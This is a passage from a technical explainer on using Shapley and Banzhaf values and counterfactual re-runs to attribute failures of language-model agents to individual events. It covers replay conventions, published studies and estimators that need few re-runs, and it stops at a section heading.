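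The difference can be much larger when the agent makes one of the errors most of the time. Suppose it misreads orders like this one 90% of the time but skips the policy check only 10% of the time. The failure rate is still 0.09, but now v(A) = 0.1 and v(B) = 0.9. The Shapley contribution of the misreading is (0.01 + 0.10)/2 = 0.055, and that of the skipped check is (0.81 + 0.90)/2 = 0.855. Yet completely fixing either error would prevent every wrong refund on this request.

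Lee and colleagues consider this preference for unusual events an advantage. Oxygen is technically a cause of a forest fire, but people would rather hear about the lightning. Their version of the Shapley value compares each variable with its usual behaviour, much as a redraw does, and also gives 0.455 to A and B in the original refund case. The skipped check is the more informative explanation of why this run failed when most runs succeed. To decide what to repair, however, the analyst should estimate the effect of each proposed repair directly.

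### How the analyst divides the log

The contributions also depend on what counts as one event. Suppose the log records the misreading as two events, a thought and a note, and the agent reads the order again whenever it redraws either. The run is the same, but the piece of 0.49 now requires three events, so each gets a third of it. The skipped check's contribution drops from 0.455 to 0.21 + 0.163 = 0.373, while the combined contribution of the thought and the note rises from 0.455 to 0.537. Splitting the misreading gives the same result as giving it twice the weight of the skipped check when dividing the 0.49.

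Repeating an error can instead reduce its total share. In the glove example, the owners of one right-hand and one left-hand glove each get 0.5. If a second left-hand glove is added, there is still only one pair to sell, but the right-hand glove's share rises to 0.667 and the two left-hand gloves split the remaining 0.333. Similarly, if an agent states a mistaken conclusion twice and either statement would have been enough, the two statements together get a smaller share than a single statement would have.

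Shapley points out that splitting does not always matter. In a model of landowners who pool their land and labour, dividing players who are already small compared with the whole hardly changes the values. This may reassure an analyst whose outcome depends a little on each of many events, but it does not apply to a failure that depends on two decisions. It would be safer to fix the division into events before seeing any results, and to check whether a coarser or finer one changes the ranking.

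The Banzhaf value, an alternative from the study of voting power, solves part of the problem. It gives equal weight to every coalition instead of every order:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

For two events, the Banzhaf value is the same as the Shapley value. Grabisch and Roubens show that its defining property is that a player formed by merging two others gets the sum of their values. If we split the misreading into the thought and the note, each therefore gets 0.2275, and their sum is still 0.455. But the skipped check falls to 0.3325, further than it does under the Shapley value. The total falls from 0.91 to 0.7875, so the Banzhaf value is not efficient.

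### Naming causes without dividing the effect

Philosophers and computer scientists who study actual causation, or what caused a particular outcome, usually try to identify causes without dividing the effect among them. In the original version of the best-known formal account, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, an event is a cause if changing it would change the outcome under some suitable setting of the other events. For the faulty payment, D is a cause because it would have decided the outcome if the agent had entered the right account, and the same reasoning makes E a cause. In Halpern's 2015 version, the other events have to stay as they actually were, so the cause is D and E together, and each is only part of it. Both versions count A and B as separate causes of the wrong refund, since correcting either one would have prevented it.

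Hana Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility in 2004. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the event decides the outcome. A and B have a responsibility of 1 each, because k = 0, while D and E have 1/2 each, because the agent would first have to get the other step right. These values don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they don't divide a joint effect between events. They also don't depend on how likely the agent was to make each error. If it misread orders 90% of the time and skipped the check 10% of the time, both errors would still have a responsibility of 1, while their Shapley contributions would be 0.055 and 0.855.

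## Changing several events in a run that then takes a different course

To calculate a Shapley contribution, we have to keep some later events as they were even after changing earlier ones. In the refund case, for example, we keep the polite reply (event C) while the agent reads the order again (event A) and decides again whether to check the policy (event B). In 91% of these re-runs, the agent doesn't pay the refund, so the recorded reply confirming the refund is false.

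This has made no difference so far, because we counted only wrong refunds as failures. Suppose the shop also counts a run as failed if the agent confirms a refund it never paid. The recorded run still fails only because of the payment. But if we force the agent to send the recorded reply in every re-run, all of them fail, either because the agent pays the wrong refund or because its reply is false. v(C) is then 1 instead of 0.09.

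The contributions therefore depend on how we treat kept events after the run has changed. In the table, we use the stricter score and assume that a newly written reply is always truthful. The safe actions in the second row are a correct reading, a policy check and no reply.

| Kept events | Other events | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeated | Redrawn | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.537 |
| Always repeated | Safe actions | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
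| Repeated only if the situation matches the record | Redrawn | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0 |

Forced replay, which always repeats the kept events, makes the harmless reply look like the main cause. Checking the Shapley axioms doesn't reveal this problem, because they take v as given. All three rows satisfy the axioms, and each row adds up to the total effect for its own choice of replacements.

### Forced replay in simulated societies

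In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) combine forced replay with safe actions to find which actions led to an extreme event, such as a market crash, in simulated societies of language-model agents. They treat every action by every agent as a separate player. To evaluate a set S of actions, they make the agents repeat the actions in S and replace all other actions with safe ones that experts chose in advance. The simulated world responds according to its own rules.

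| | Economy | Market | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Average length | 33.8 steps | 27.2 steps | 20.6 steps |
| Actions | Work or not; choose how much to consume | Buy, sell or hold each of ten indices | Post or not; like, dislike or ignore posts |
| Safe action | Work and consume a proportion of 0.8 | Hold | Do nothing |
| Risk | Volatility of inflation | Volatility of the market index | Variance of the agents' beliefs |

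An extreme event occurs when the risk first exceeds a threshold, also chosen by experts. Here v(S) is the risk at that step minus the risk when every action is safe, so it isn't a probability. In the economy and the market, the risk is a moving average of squared forecast errors:

Rₜ = 0.94·Rₜ₋₁ + 0.06·e²ₜ₋₁

The forecast is that inflation, or the market's return, will stay the same as in the previous step, and e is the forecast's error.

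Every action in a re-run is either repeated or safe, so the re-runs presumably never call the language models. This would explain how Tang and colleagues could do so many. They average across 1,000 random orders, which takes about 338,000 re-runs for an economy of average length.

Under this convention, the contributions leave out how agents react to each other. Suppose one agent sells, the price falls, and nine others sell because of the fall. If we replace the first sale and keep the other nine, those agents still sell, although they no longer have a reason to. We then attribute the effect of the nine later sales to the agents who made them, and only the direct effect of the first sale to the first seller.

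Some repeated actions also have nothing left to act on. An agent in this market always sells its entire holding of an index, so if a safe action has replaced the purchase, it may have nothing to sell. An agent may also have to like a post that nobody has written. The contributions depend on how the simulation handles these cases.

### Sums by time, agent and behaviour

Shapley contributions are additive, so Tang and colleagues could sum them for each time step, agent or type of behaviour. They did this for five language models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, using five extreme runs per model in each simulation.

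To measure how early the risk arises, they find the step T* at which the accumulated contributions first exceed 90% of the threshold. The latency is (T − T*)/T, where T is the step at which the extreme event occurs. The average latency was 0.46 to 0.79 in the economy, depending on the model, 0.03 to 0.22 in the market, and at most 0.02 in the social network. In an economy that lasts 34 steps, most of the risk would therefore come from actions in the first 7 to 18 steps, whereas in the social network it builds up until just before the event.

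Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events, but their numbers don't show this very clearly. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents contribute equally. If k of N agents contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the coefficient is 1 − k/N. The averages for agents were between 0.33 and 0.61. If six of ten agents shared the whole effect equally, the coefficient would be 0.4, and even 0.61 corresponds to about four of ten. Contributions were more concentrated when grouped by type of behaviour, at 0.51 to 0.75, but the sum for a behaviour includes every time it occurs, so a behaviour can rank high because it is common.

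Another conclusion is that agents tend to raise or lower the risk together. To measure this, the absolute value of the summed contributions at each step is divided by the sum of their absolute values. The ratio is 1 if all contributions have the same sign. In the market it averaged 0.25 to 0.35, but ten equally large contributions with random signs would give 0.25, and unequal ones would usually give more. The market therefore shows little sign of coordination. The evidence is stronger for the economy (0.37 to 0.60) and the social network (0.42 to 0.73, where chance would give about 0.18).

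They also report that agents with large total contributions are often unstable, meaning their contributions vary a lot between steps. This is partly arithmetic, because a single very large contribution increases both the total and the variation.

To test the contributions, Tang and colleagues replaced the three or ten highest-scoring actions in each run with safe ones and measured how far the risk fell. They repeated this with random scores, scores from two methods in which a language model assigns them, and scores from a method based on AgenTracer. The Shapley contributions gave the largest reduction in 24 of 30 comparisons. In the market, replacing the top ten actions reduced the risk by 51 to 78%. (The top-three results for the market are identical for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku under all five methods, so one set is probably a copying error.) The test favours their method somewhat,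 because both the test and the attribution use the same safe actions. In the economy with Qwen-Plus, replacing the top three actions raised the risk by 32%, so the actions with the largest contributions are not always the best ones to replace together.

### Repeating an action only while the situation matches

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use the convention in the last row of our first table. Their aim is to train agents by reinforcement learning, where the algorithm has to find out which actions earned a reward. They simulate a set S step by step:

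1. If the event is outside S, draw an action from a baseline policy.
2. If the event is in S and the current state is the same as in the recorded run, repeat the recorded action.
3. If the event is in S but the state is different, let the agent choose again.
4. If both the state and the action match the record, reuse the recorded result. Otherwise, let the environment produce a new one.

(Li and colleagues use "coalition" for the replaced actions, the reverse of the usage here.) A re-run can also return to the recorded course. If its state at a later step matches the recorded state, the recorded action can be used again.

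The rule assumes that the randomness in different states is independent. Under this assumption, we can't use what the agent did after misreading the order to infer what it would have done, on that occasion, after reading it correctly. Li and colleagues point out that we can represent any decision process this way without changing its probabilities. But this also means that no number of ordinary runs can confirm the assumption, because other assumptions about the randomness fit the same runs and lead to different counterfactuals.

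The rule makes sense for the polite reply, but it has a surprising effect on the faulty payment, where the agent entered the wrong amount (event D) and then the wrong account (event E). Suppose we keep E and redraw D. In 70% of re-runs, the agent enters the right amount. The situation at E then differs from the record, so the agent chooses the account again and gets it wrong only 30% of the time. This gives

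v(E) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

which is the same as v(∅). The wrong amount therefore gets the whole effect of 0.49 and the wrong account gets 0, whereas forced replay gives them 0.245 each. If the agent had made the errors in the opposite order, the wrong account would get everything.

Forced replay seems better here, because the amount doesn't affect which account is right. The matching rule could give the same result if we left the amount out of the state when comparing situations at E. The analyst therefore has to decide which differences matter for each decision.

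### When the state is a text

With a language model, we have to decide which states to treat as the same, because the model's state includes the whole history and a redrawn event rarely has exactly the same wording as the original. If we count every difference in wording as a different state, keeping an event has an effect only if we also keep everything before it.

Suppose the agent greets the customer before it misreads the order, and we go back to counting only wrong refunds. If we redraw the greeting, its wording changes, so the agent makes all its later decisions again and the probability of failure is 0.09. Keeping the greeting and the misreading raises the probability to 0.3, and keeping the skipped policy check as well raises it to 1. The first increase of 0.21 requires two events, so they share it equally. The second increase of 0.70 requires all three. The contributions are

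greeting: 0.21/2 + 0.70/3 = 0.338

misreading: 0.21/2 + 0.70/3 = 0.338

skipped check: 0.70/3 = 0.233

The greeting gets the same Shapley value as the misreading, although the greeting's content had no effect. We found the same confound when restarting the run at a single step, and the Shapley value doesn't remove it.

A better comparison would use only the facts relevant to the next decision, such as how the agent read the order and whether it has paid anything. Li and colleagues didn't need to solve this problem because they tested their method in small artificial environments, such as DoorKey, a grid puzzle with only 400 possible states.

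### The baseline policy

In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Li and colleagues attributed a successful run of 13 steps using two baselines. When random actions replaced the recorded ones, almost all steps had similar contributions because the run needed each one. The contributions declined after the door, where random movements were increasingly likely to reach the goal.

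The second baseline was a policy that takes the shortest path to the goal but ignores walls. It can already walk from the door to the goal, so the steps after the door got almost no credit. Picking up the key, opening the door five steps later and moving through the first room split the rest about equally, although neither picking up the key nor opening the door earned an immediate reward.

For training, they use the agent's own policy as the baseline, which is equivalent to the fresh draws we have used for most of the refund case.

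### Skill and luck

Li and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that first chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last action determines whether it gets a reward. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward, whatever the agent does later. They argue that the last action should get credit only on the skill branch, and that the first action should get more credit there than on the luck branch. In their comparison, only the counterfactual Shapley value met both requirements.

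We can work through a small example of this with an agent that makes both choices at random. We assume that the coin is tossed as soon as the agent enters the luck branch. Contributions are now measured in reward, so a positive number means that the action helped.

| Recorded run | First action | Last action |
|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right last action | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Luck branch, toss won | 0.25 | 0 |
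| Luck branch, toss lost | −0.25 | 0 |

In the skill run, keeping both actions guarantees a reward of 1, and redrawing both gives 0.5 on average. If we keep only the first, the agent has to guess the last action, which also gives 0.5 on average. If we keep only the last, half the re-runs return to the skill branch and succeed, and the others depend on the toss, so the average is 0.75. Averaging each action's contribution over the two orders gives the numbers in the first row.

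The last action on the luck branch correctly gets 0, but the first action gets more credit after a won toss than in the skill run. The ordering Li and colleagues want holds only if we average the won and lost tosses, which gives 0 for the luck branch. This average suits training, but the contribution in a single recorded run still includes the luck that followed the action.

In their training experiments, Li and colleagues replaced the usual rewards with these contributions. With 100 steps and no added noise in the rewards, several older methods matched or outperformed theirs. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3, their method succeeded more often than any other. It simulated one extra run per episode, which doubled the computation, but needed at most a quarter as many episodes. The contributions are therefore a useful training signal in noisy environments, but these experiments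 don't show how accurately they would explain a single failure of a language-model agent.

### Keeping the luck of the recorded run

Suppose an agent uses a slow tool, and the run fails because the server is overloaded, which occurs 10% of the time. A faster tool would have worked with or without the overload. To explain this failure, we keep the overload from the recorded run. Choosing the slow tool then raises the probability of failure from 0 to 1, so its contribution is 1. To measure how risky the slow tool is in general, we average over new server loads, which gives a contribution of only 0.1.

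Sharma and colleagues distinguish their Counterfactual-Shapley value, or CF-Shapley, from an earlier method called do-Shapley. CF-Shapley keeps the random noise of the recorded case in every term of the formula, while do-Shapley averages over it.

To keep the noise, they first infer it. They assume each variable is a predictable value plus noise, so they subtract the prediction from the recorded value. They then set some inputs to reference values and recalculate everything that depends on them with the same noise. For example, if a model predicts 12 advertisements per search and the record shows 13, the noise is +1. If the model would predict 9 with lower demand from advertisers, the counterfactual value is 9 + 1 = 10.

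Each test on simulated data from an advertising system involved two changes, one of which clearly mattered more. CF-Shapley identified that change almost every time when advertisers' demand had changed, and 70 to 80% of the time when the number of searches had changed. Neither do-Shapley nor the ordinary Shapley value exceeded 50%. But both relied on a single model of the overall result, which predicted less accurately than the separate models behind CF-Shapley, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the noise.

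We can't find the noise behind a sentence by subtracting a prediction from it, so keeping a language model's noise would mean replaying its stored random draws. This is usually impossible with a hosted model.

The matching rule falls between these two approaches because it keeps the recorded randomness where the state and the action match and draws new randomness elsewhere. As a result, it can credit an action for luck. Suppose the agent takes an irrelevant action just before a coin toss and then wins the toss. If we replace that action with a different one, the rule draws a new toss, which the agent loses half the time. The irrelevant action therefore gets a positive contribution. CF-Shapley would keep the original result of the toss, so the action would get 0.

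### Later agents as players

The Shapley players can also be agents instead of events. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the effect of a single action on the outcome among the agents whose later decisions transmitted that effect.

The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. In each round, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. The treatment succeeds if the patient survives for 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. In one failed case, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% probability of success.

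Part of this effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have changed their later decisions. To isolate this part, Triantafyllou and colleagues keep the original treatment at step 10 but replace all later decisions with those that would have followed the new treatment. This raises the probability of success to 37.4%, an increase that accounts for 45.6% of the total effect. The remaining 54.4% comes from the treatment's influence on the patient's condition.

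The two parts add up to the total effect if we measure the remaining part, the influence on the environment, after the agents' decisions have already changed. They didn't add up in a separate grid-world test that used forced replay, which changes the treatment but repeats all the later decisions. Similarly, the effects of events A and B add up only if we restore one event and then the other.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part between the clinician and the AI. For each set of agents, those in the set make the decisions they would have made after the new treatment, and the others repeat their recorded decisions. The researchers suggest holding the clinician responsible for 73.5% of the total effect, which leaves 26.5% for the AI's later recommendations. They reason that a clinician should be able to predict how a treatment affects the patient, but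 not necessarily how the AI will respond to it.

They repeated the analysis for 600 failed treatments and selected 8,728 alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The separate effects of the clinician and the AI differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, so dividing the joint effect between them requires something like the Shapley value. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. This result is sensible, but it tests the method only in a simulator.

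The grid-world test shows a serious limitation for teams of language-model agents. A language model acts as planner and instructs two actors, which collect and deliver objects. When the experimenters force one actor to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the planner sends that actor to a different destination. Yet the planner gets a contribution of 0, and the actor gets the agents' entire share. The planner affects the environment only through its messages, but the calculation sets the actor's movements directly, so the messages make no difference. Any agent that only talks to other agents would get 0 for the same reason. To find an error that spread through messages, an analyst should treat the messages as players and let the recipients respond to them.

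### Blocks of events

An analyst can also keep or replace several events together. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), for example, uses blocks that each combine a phase of the run with a type of input. Events in the same block can't contradict each other, because they stay or change together, but events in different blocks still can. Suppose we use the stricter score from the beginning of this section and combine the skipped check and the polite reply into one block. If we keep the block and redraw the misreading, the agent still confirms refunds that it hasn't paid. Under forced replay, the block gets 0.805 and the misreading 0.105.

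The block's contribution is also larger than the sum of its two events' contributions, 0.187 and 0.537, which add up to 0.723 before rounding. Tang and colleagues attribute the effect to single actions and then add up the results, so their sums for an agent or a time step can differ from what we would get by treating the agent or the step as one player. If we want to know what a whole phase contributed, we should make it a block from the start.

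### Runs that end early or take longer

A changed run may end before some of the recorded events can happen. This can occur in Combinatorial Lock, an environment Li and colleagues use in their experiments. At each step, the agent can either continue along a chain or take a shortcut, which ends the run immediately. The reward for the shortcut is always less than half the discounted reward for reaching the end. Once the agent takes the shortcut, keeping later actions in S has no effect, because the agent never gets to them.

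Late events can still receive as large a share as early ones. Suppose the shortcut gave no reward, and the agent completed a chain of 25 steps. If the baseline takes the right action half the time, replacing m of the recorded actions gives an expected reward of 0.5ᵐ, wherever in the chain those actions are. All 25 actions therefore get about 0.04 each, even though most re-runs with several replacements end before the last action.

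In the training experiment, every method started with one recorded success. Only one method still worked on chains of more than ten steps. It combined the Shapley contributions with extra practice on the runs where those contributions were largest. Its results also got worse on the longest chains, because randomly chosen replacements almost never leave the whole path intact. It needed fewer episodes than the other methods, but it ran 16 extra simulations per episode, so it didn't save computation overall.

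A different problem arises when a run takes more steps than the record. Suppose a new reading of the order leads the agent to ask the customer for a receipt, so it reaches the policy decision one step later than in the record. Li and colleagues compare states at the same step number, so the decision would not match even if nothing relevant had changed. An analyst can avoid this by matching decisions by their subject. The request for a receipt has no counterpart in the record, so it can't belong to S. The agent has to choose it freely, and its effect on the outcome counts towards the events whose replacement led to it.

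If a kept event never occurs in the re-run, the analyst can force it in, which risks the kind of false confirmation that made the polite reply look harmful, or leave it out, in which case the re-run preserves less of S than the formula implies. When we keep only the polite reply in the refund case, for instance, the agent repeats it in 9% of re-runs. It would help to publish this percentage for each event along with its contribution.

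## Estimating Shapley contributions with few re-runs

A run with 20 events has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 coalitions, and the Shapley formula needs the failure probability v(S) of each one. Running each coalition once would take about 44 days at the speed of Zhang's household tasks, and one re-run shows only whether the agent failed that time. A run with 66 events has about 7 × 10¹⁹ coalitions. In practice, we have to estimate the contributions from a small sample.

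### Sampling random orders

The standard method is permutation sampling, which Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada published in 2009. A Shapley contribution is an average over all orders in which we could restore the events, so we can estimate it by averaging over some of them:

1. Put the n events in a random order.
2. Re-run the agent K times with every event redrawn, and record the share of re-runs that fail.
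3. Restore the next event in the order to its factual value. Re-run the agent K times with the events restored so far, and credit the new event with the change in the share of failures.
4. Repeat step 3 until every event is back.
5. Do the same for M random orders and average each event's credits.

Restoring every event gives the recorded failure, so the last coalition needs no re-runs. Each order therefore takes n × K re-runs, and M orders take M × n × K. For n = 20 events, M = 100 orders and K = 1 re-run per coalition, the total is 2,000 re-runs.

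The credits of two neighbouring events in an order both use the re-runs done between them. If a coalition happens to fail more often in those re-runs than it would on average, the event we have just restored gets too much credit and the next gets too little by the same amount. The credits in an order therefore always add up to 1 minus the share of failures in step 2.

### Why one re-run per coalition is usually best

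With a fixed budget, we can use many orders with one re-run per coalition, or fewer orders with several. Let σ²ₒ be the variance of an event's true marginal contribution from one order to another. Let σ²ᵣ be the average variance of the difference between two single re-runs, one with the event kept and one with it redrawn. If all re-runs are independent, the variance of the estimated contribution is

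(σ²ₒ + σ²ᵣ/K) / M

For a fixed product M × K = T, we can replace M with T/K, which gives

(K·σ²ₒ + σ²ᵣ) / T

A larger K increases this unless σ²ₒ is zero. Another re-run of the same coalition averages out only the agent's randomness, while a new order also averages out the variation between orders.

In the refund case, the misreading (event A) adds 0.21 to the probability of failure if we restore it before the skipped policy check (event B) and 0.70 if we restore it afterwards. Each value differs from their mean of 0.455 by 0.245, so σ²ₒ = 0.245² = 0.060. If A is restored first, the difference between two single re-runs with separate random draws has a variance of 0.292, as we found earlier. If A is restored second, the re-run with A always fails, so only the re-run without A varies, with a variance of 0.21. The average of the two variances is σ²ᵣ = 0.251.

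For M × K = 200, the standard error of A's contribution is then

- K = 1, M = 200: √((0.060 + 0.251)/200) = 0.039
- K = 10, M = 20: √((0.060 + 0.025)/20) = 0.065

K = 1 and K = 10 take the same number of re-runs, but with K = 10 we would need 2.7 times as many to match the precision of K = 1. The polite reply (event C) adds nothing in any order, so its standard error is 0.031 for both values of K.

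### Set-up costs and repeated coalitions

This result assumes that every re-run costs the same. Sometimes preparing a coalition is expensive, for example because we have to repeat 59 recorded steps, and several re-runs can then branch off from the prepared state. If the preparation costs as much as c re-runs, the best K is about

√(c × σ²ᵣ/σ²ₒ)

For event A, this is roughly 2√c. With c = 5, re-running each coalition five times instead of once lowers the variance by about 40% for the same total compute.

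When a run has only a few events, random orders keep repeating the same coalitions, so we can pool each coalition's re-runs. If we leave out the polite reply, 200 orders take 400 re-runs. About 200 of these redraw both events, 100 keep only A and 100 keep only B. If we estimate v for each coalition from all its re-runs and put the estimates into the Shapley formula, A's standard error falls from 0.039 to 0.034, because it no longer matters how often each order came up. Shah instead re-runs a coalition each time it comes up, because reusing the stored result would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

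With eight events, there are only 255 coalitions to run, so we could run each one several times. If a coalition always gives the same outcome, as in a deterministic simulation, a second run would add nothing, so it also makes sense to store the results.

### Reversed orders and equal positions

Shah runs each random order both forwards and backwards. If A comes before B in one order, it comes after B in the other, so apart from the agent's randomness, every pair of orders gives A a contribution of exactly 0.455. This removes the variance between orders and lowers the standard error with 200 orders from 0.039 to 0.035. The choice of K then makes no difference. If we can also share random draws between neighbouring coalitions, the standard error falls to 0.031.

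Reversal works this well whenever events interact only in pairs, because every other event comes before A in exactly one of the two orders. If a failure needs three events together, reversal removes half of the variance between orders.

Another approach is to control an event's position in the order. The Shapley contribution is also the average over k = 0, 1, …, n − 1 of the mean marginal contribution when exactly k other events are already in place. Random orders give each position the right weight only on average, but we can make the weights exact by rotating every order, so that ABC is followed by BCA and CAB. In the refund case, this reduces σ²ₒ for event A from 0.060 to 0.020. The remaining variance comes from orders with one event before A, where A's marginal contribution depends on whether that event is the skipped check or the polite reply. An analyst can extend this method, called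 stratification, by assigning more re-runs to the positions where an event's effect varies most.

### Stopping an order early

Shah avoids stopping an order as soon as v(S) is close to its final value and giving the remaining events no credit. This would save re-runs, but it can skip a decisive late step.

Suppose an agent opens the wrong customer's order (event F), notices the mistake and switches to the right one (event G), and then enters the wrong amount (event H). For simplicity, assume that redrawing F or H never repeats the error, and that the agent never notices the mistake when G is redrawn. If we restore F first, v rises from 0 to 1. A program that stops there doesn't measure how restoring G would bring v back to 0 and then restoring H would raise it to 1 again. The true contributions are 0.33 for F, −0.17 for G and 0.83 for H. With early stopping, G gets 0 and H gets 0.67, even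 though H made the recorded run fail.

Random outcomes can also make a program stop too early. With K = 1, one failed re-run gives an estimate of v(S) = 1, which looks like the final value even if the true probability of failure is 0.3. In the refund case, a program that stops at the first failed re-run would on average give A and B 0.41 each and the polite reply 0.09. The reply gets credit because it is sometimes the event we have just restored when the agent happens to fail. Averaging over more orders would not remove this bias.

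### Fitting all the contributions together

In permutation sampling, each re-run affects the estimates for at most two events, even though the coalition contains information about all of them. KernelSHAP, a popular method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, makes better use of it by treating the problem as a regression. It looks for numbers x₁, …, xₙ such that the sum for the events in S is as close as possible to v(S) − v(∅) for every coalition S. More precisely, it minimises

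Σ w(|S|) × [ Σ xᵢ over i in S − (v(S) − v(∅)) ]²

under the condition that all the xᵢ add up to v(all events) − v(∅). The weight of a coalition with s of the n events is

w(s) = 1 / [ (n choose s) × s × (n − s) ]

With these weights, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley contributions. For the wrong refund, the two numbers must add up to 0.91, but each single-event coalition alone would give 0.21, so the best fit is 0.455 each.

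KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to w and solves the regression on that sample. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, regard this choice of probabilities as a heuristic. They instead sample by leverage scores, which measure how much a single row of data can influence a regression. Here, leverage scores give every coalition size the same total probability, so the program picks a size from 1 to n − 1 at random and then a random coalition of that size.

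They prove that a number of coalitions roughly proportional to n log n is enough for the regression to fit almost as well as it would with all of them. This also limits the error in the contributions, but the limit depends on how well the best possible fit describes v. In experiments on predictions from ordinary machine-learning models, their method had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library. The advantage was especially large when there were few samples relative to the number of players and when the values of v were noisy, as is usual with agents. They did not test the method on agents.

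Both methods work better with paired sampling, which pairs each sampled coalition S with the coalition of all events not in S. Using each order in reverse as well has the same effect, because the events restored first in one direction are restored last in the other. The SHAP library also avoids evaluating the same coalition twice. This isn't necessarily an advantage for an agent that samples at random, because a second re-run of the same coalition may end differently.

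An analyst who uses regression should re-run the agent more times for the empty coalition, in which every event is redrawn, than for other coalitions. The regression treats the total of the contributions as known, so an error in v(∅) spreads across all the events.

### Updating every event from one re-run

Li and colleagues also use each coalition for every event, but without solving a regression. They first choose how many events to replace, k, with probability qₖ, and then choose k events at random. Let f be the difference between the recorded outcome and the new one. For a failed run, f is 1 if the re-run avoids the failure and 0 if it doesn't. The updates are

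- for each replaced event: + f / (k × qₖ)
- for each kept event: − f / ((n − k) × qₖ)

An event's estimated contribution is the average of its updates. For the refund case without the polite reply, their formula for qₖ means that we replace only A, only B or both, each a third of the time. If a re-run succeeds after we replace only A, then A gets +1.5 and B gets −1.5. If it succeeds after we replace both, both get +1.5. The average for A is

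1.5 × (0.7 − 0.7 + 0.91)/3 = 0.455

which is correct. Unless we replace every event, a successful re-run only moves credit between events and leaves the total unchanged.

Li and colleagues set qₖ proportional to 1/√(k(n − k)) for k < n and to 1/n for k = n. They derive this by minimising an upper bound on the variance, assuming that f could be equally large for any set of replacements. The table compares their choice of coalition sizes with others for a run of 20 events.

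| Method | Coalitions that keep 1 or 19 events | Coalitions that keep 10 events |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 30% | 3% |
| Li and colleagues | 18% | 4% |
| Musco and Witter | 11% | 5% |
| All coalitions equally likely | 0.004% | 18% |

The last row would be a very poor choice for estimating Shapley contributions, because the formula gives a large weight to coalitions that keep almost everything or almost nothing, and this sample would hardly ever include them.

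Musco and Witter warn against estimators of this kind, which average the coalitions with an event separately from those without it. These estimators never compare two similar coalitions directly, so their variance tends to be high. In the refund case, for example, Li and colleagues' estimator has a standard error of 0.062 for event A with 400 re-runs, compared with 0.039 for random orders.

For long runs, however, Li and colleagues' estimator can be more precise than sampling random orders. Suppose a failed run has 66 events, and replacing any of them gives the agent a 50% chance of success. With 6,600 re-runs, we could use 100 random orders with K = 1, for a standard error of 0.071 per event. Li and colleagues' estimator would have a standard error of 0.024. Pairing each set of replacements with its complement, as they do, would reduce this to about 0.017. Comparing similar coalitions helps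 less here because single re-runs are so noisy that even two re-runs of the same coalition often have different outcomes.

But even 0.017 is too large in this example, because the total effect of 0.5 is spread evenly over 66 events and each contributes only 0.0076. Li and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they train agents, and the noise averages out over thousands of episodes. To explain a single 13-step run in DoorKey, they sampled 4,096 coalitions, half as many as there are in total.

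They also describe shortening the re-runs by having a learned model predict the outcome instead of running the simulator to the end. This reduces the noise but can bias a contribution by up to about twice the model's largest prediction error. Their listed experiment settings leave this option off.

### Would Banzhaf values be more reliable?

The Banzhaf value gives the same weight to every coalition, which makes it less sensitive to noise than the Shapley value. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) studied this for training data. The players are training examples, and the value of a set is the accuracy of a neural network trained on it. Training involves randomness, so the same set can give a different accuracy each time.

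Wang and Jia calculated Shapley values for 20 images, five of them mislabeled, in five runs that differed only in this randomness. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.038, so the ranking from one run barely predicted the ranking from another. When images were ranked by the effect of removing one and keeping all the others, the average correlation was 0.001. A single image hardly changes a network's accuracy, so ranking images is harder than attributing a failure to two clear errors, but an event in a long agent run may have a similarly small effect.

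They then asked how large the errors in v can be before the ranking of players changes. They considered pairs of players where one is better than the other by at least a set amount, on average, at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest change to the table of coalition values that could reverse the ranking of such a pair. Among all the scoring methods that satisfy the Shapley axioms other than efficiency, the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin.

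Comparing the weights shows why. With 20 events, the Shapley value multiplies an error in v(∅) by 1/20, while the Banzhaf value multiplies it by 1/2¹⁹, or about 0.000002. However, the safety margin treats an error as equally possible in every coalition. We can choose which coalitions to re-run, so we can measure v(∅) much more precisely than the values of other coalitions, which removes part of the Banzhaf value's advantage.

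Wang and Jia estimate Banzhaf values by drawing coalitions at random, keeping each event with probability one half. For each event, they subtract the average v of the coalitions without it from the average v of those with it, so every re-run again helps estimate every event's value. In the 66-event example, the standard error would be 0.012, lower than for any of the Shapley estimators.

The Banzhaf value has this precision, but it measures something different from the Shapley value. In the same example, every event has a Banzhaf value of practically zero, since a random coalition almost never keeps 65 of 66 events. If a failure needs five events together and redraws never repeat them, each event has a Shapley value of 0.2 and a Banzhaf value of 1/16. The Banzhaf values then leave more than two thirds of the effect unassigned, or almost all of it when more events are involved. Wang and Jia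 argue that efficiency is dispensable for applications that only need a ranking. An analyst could therefore use Banzhaf values to list events to inspect, but not to divide the effect of a failure among them.

### How close do random orders get?

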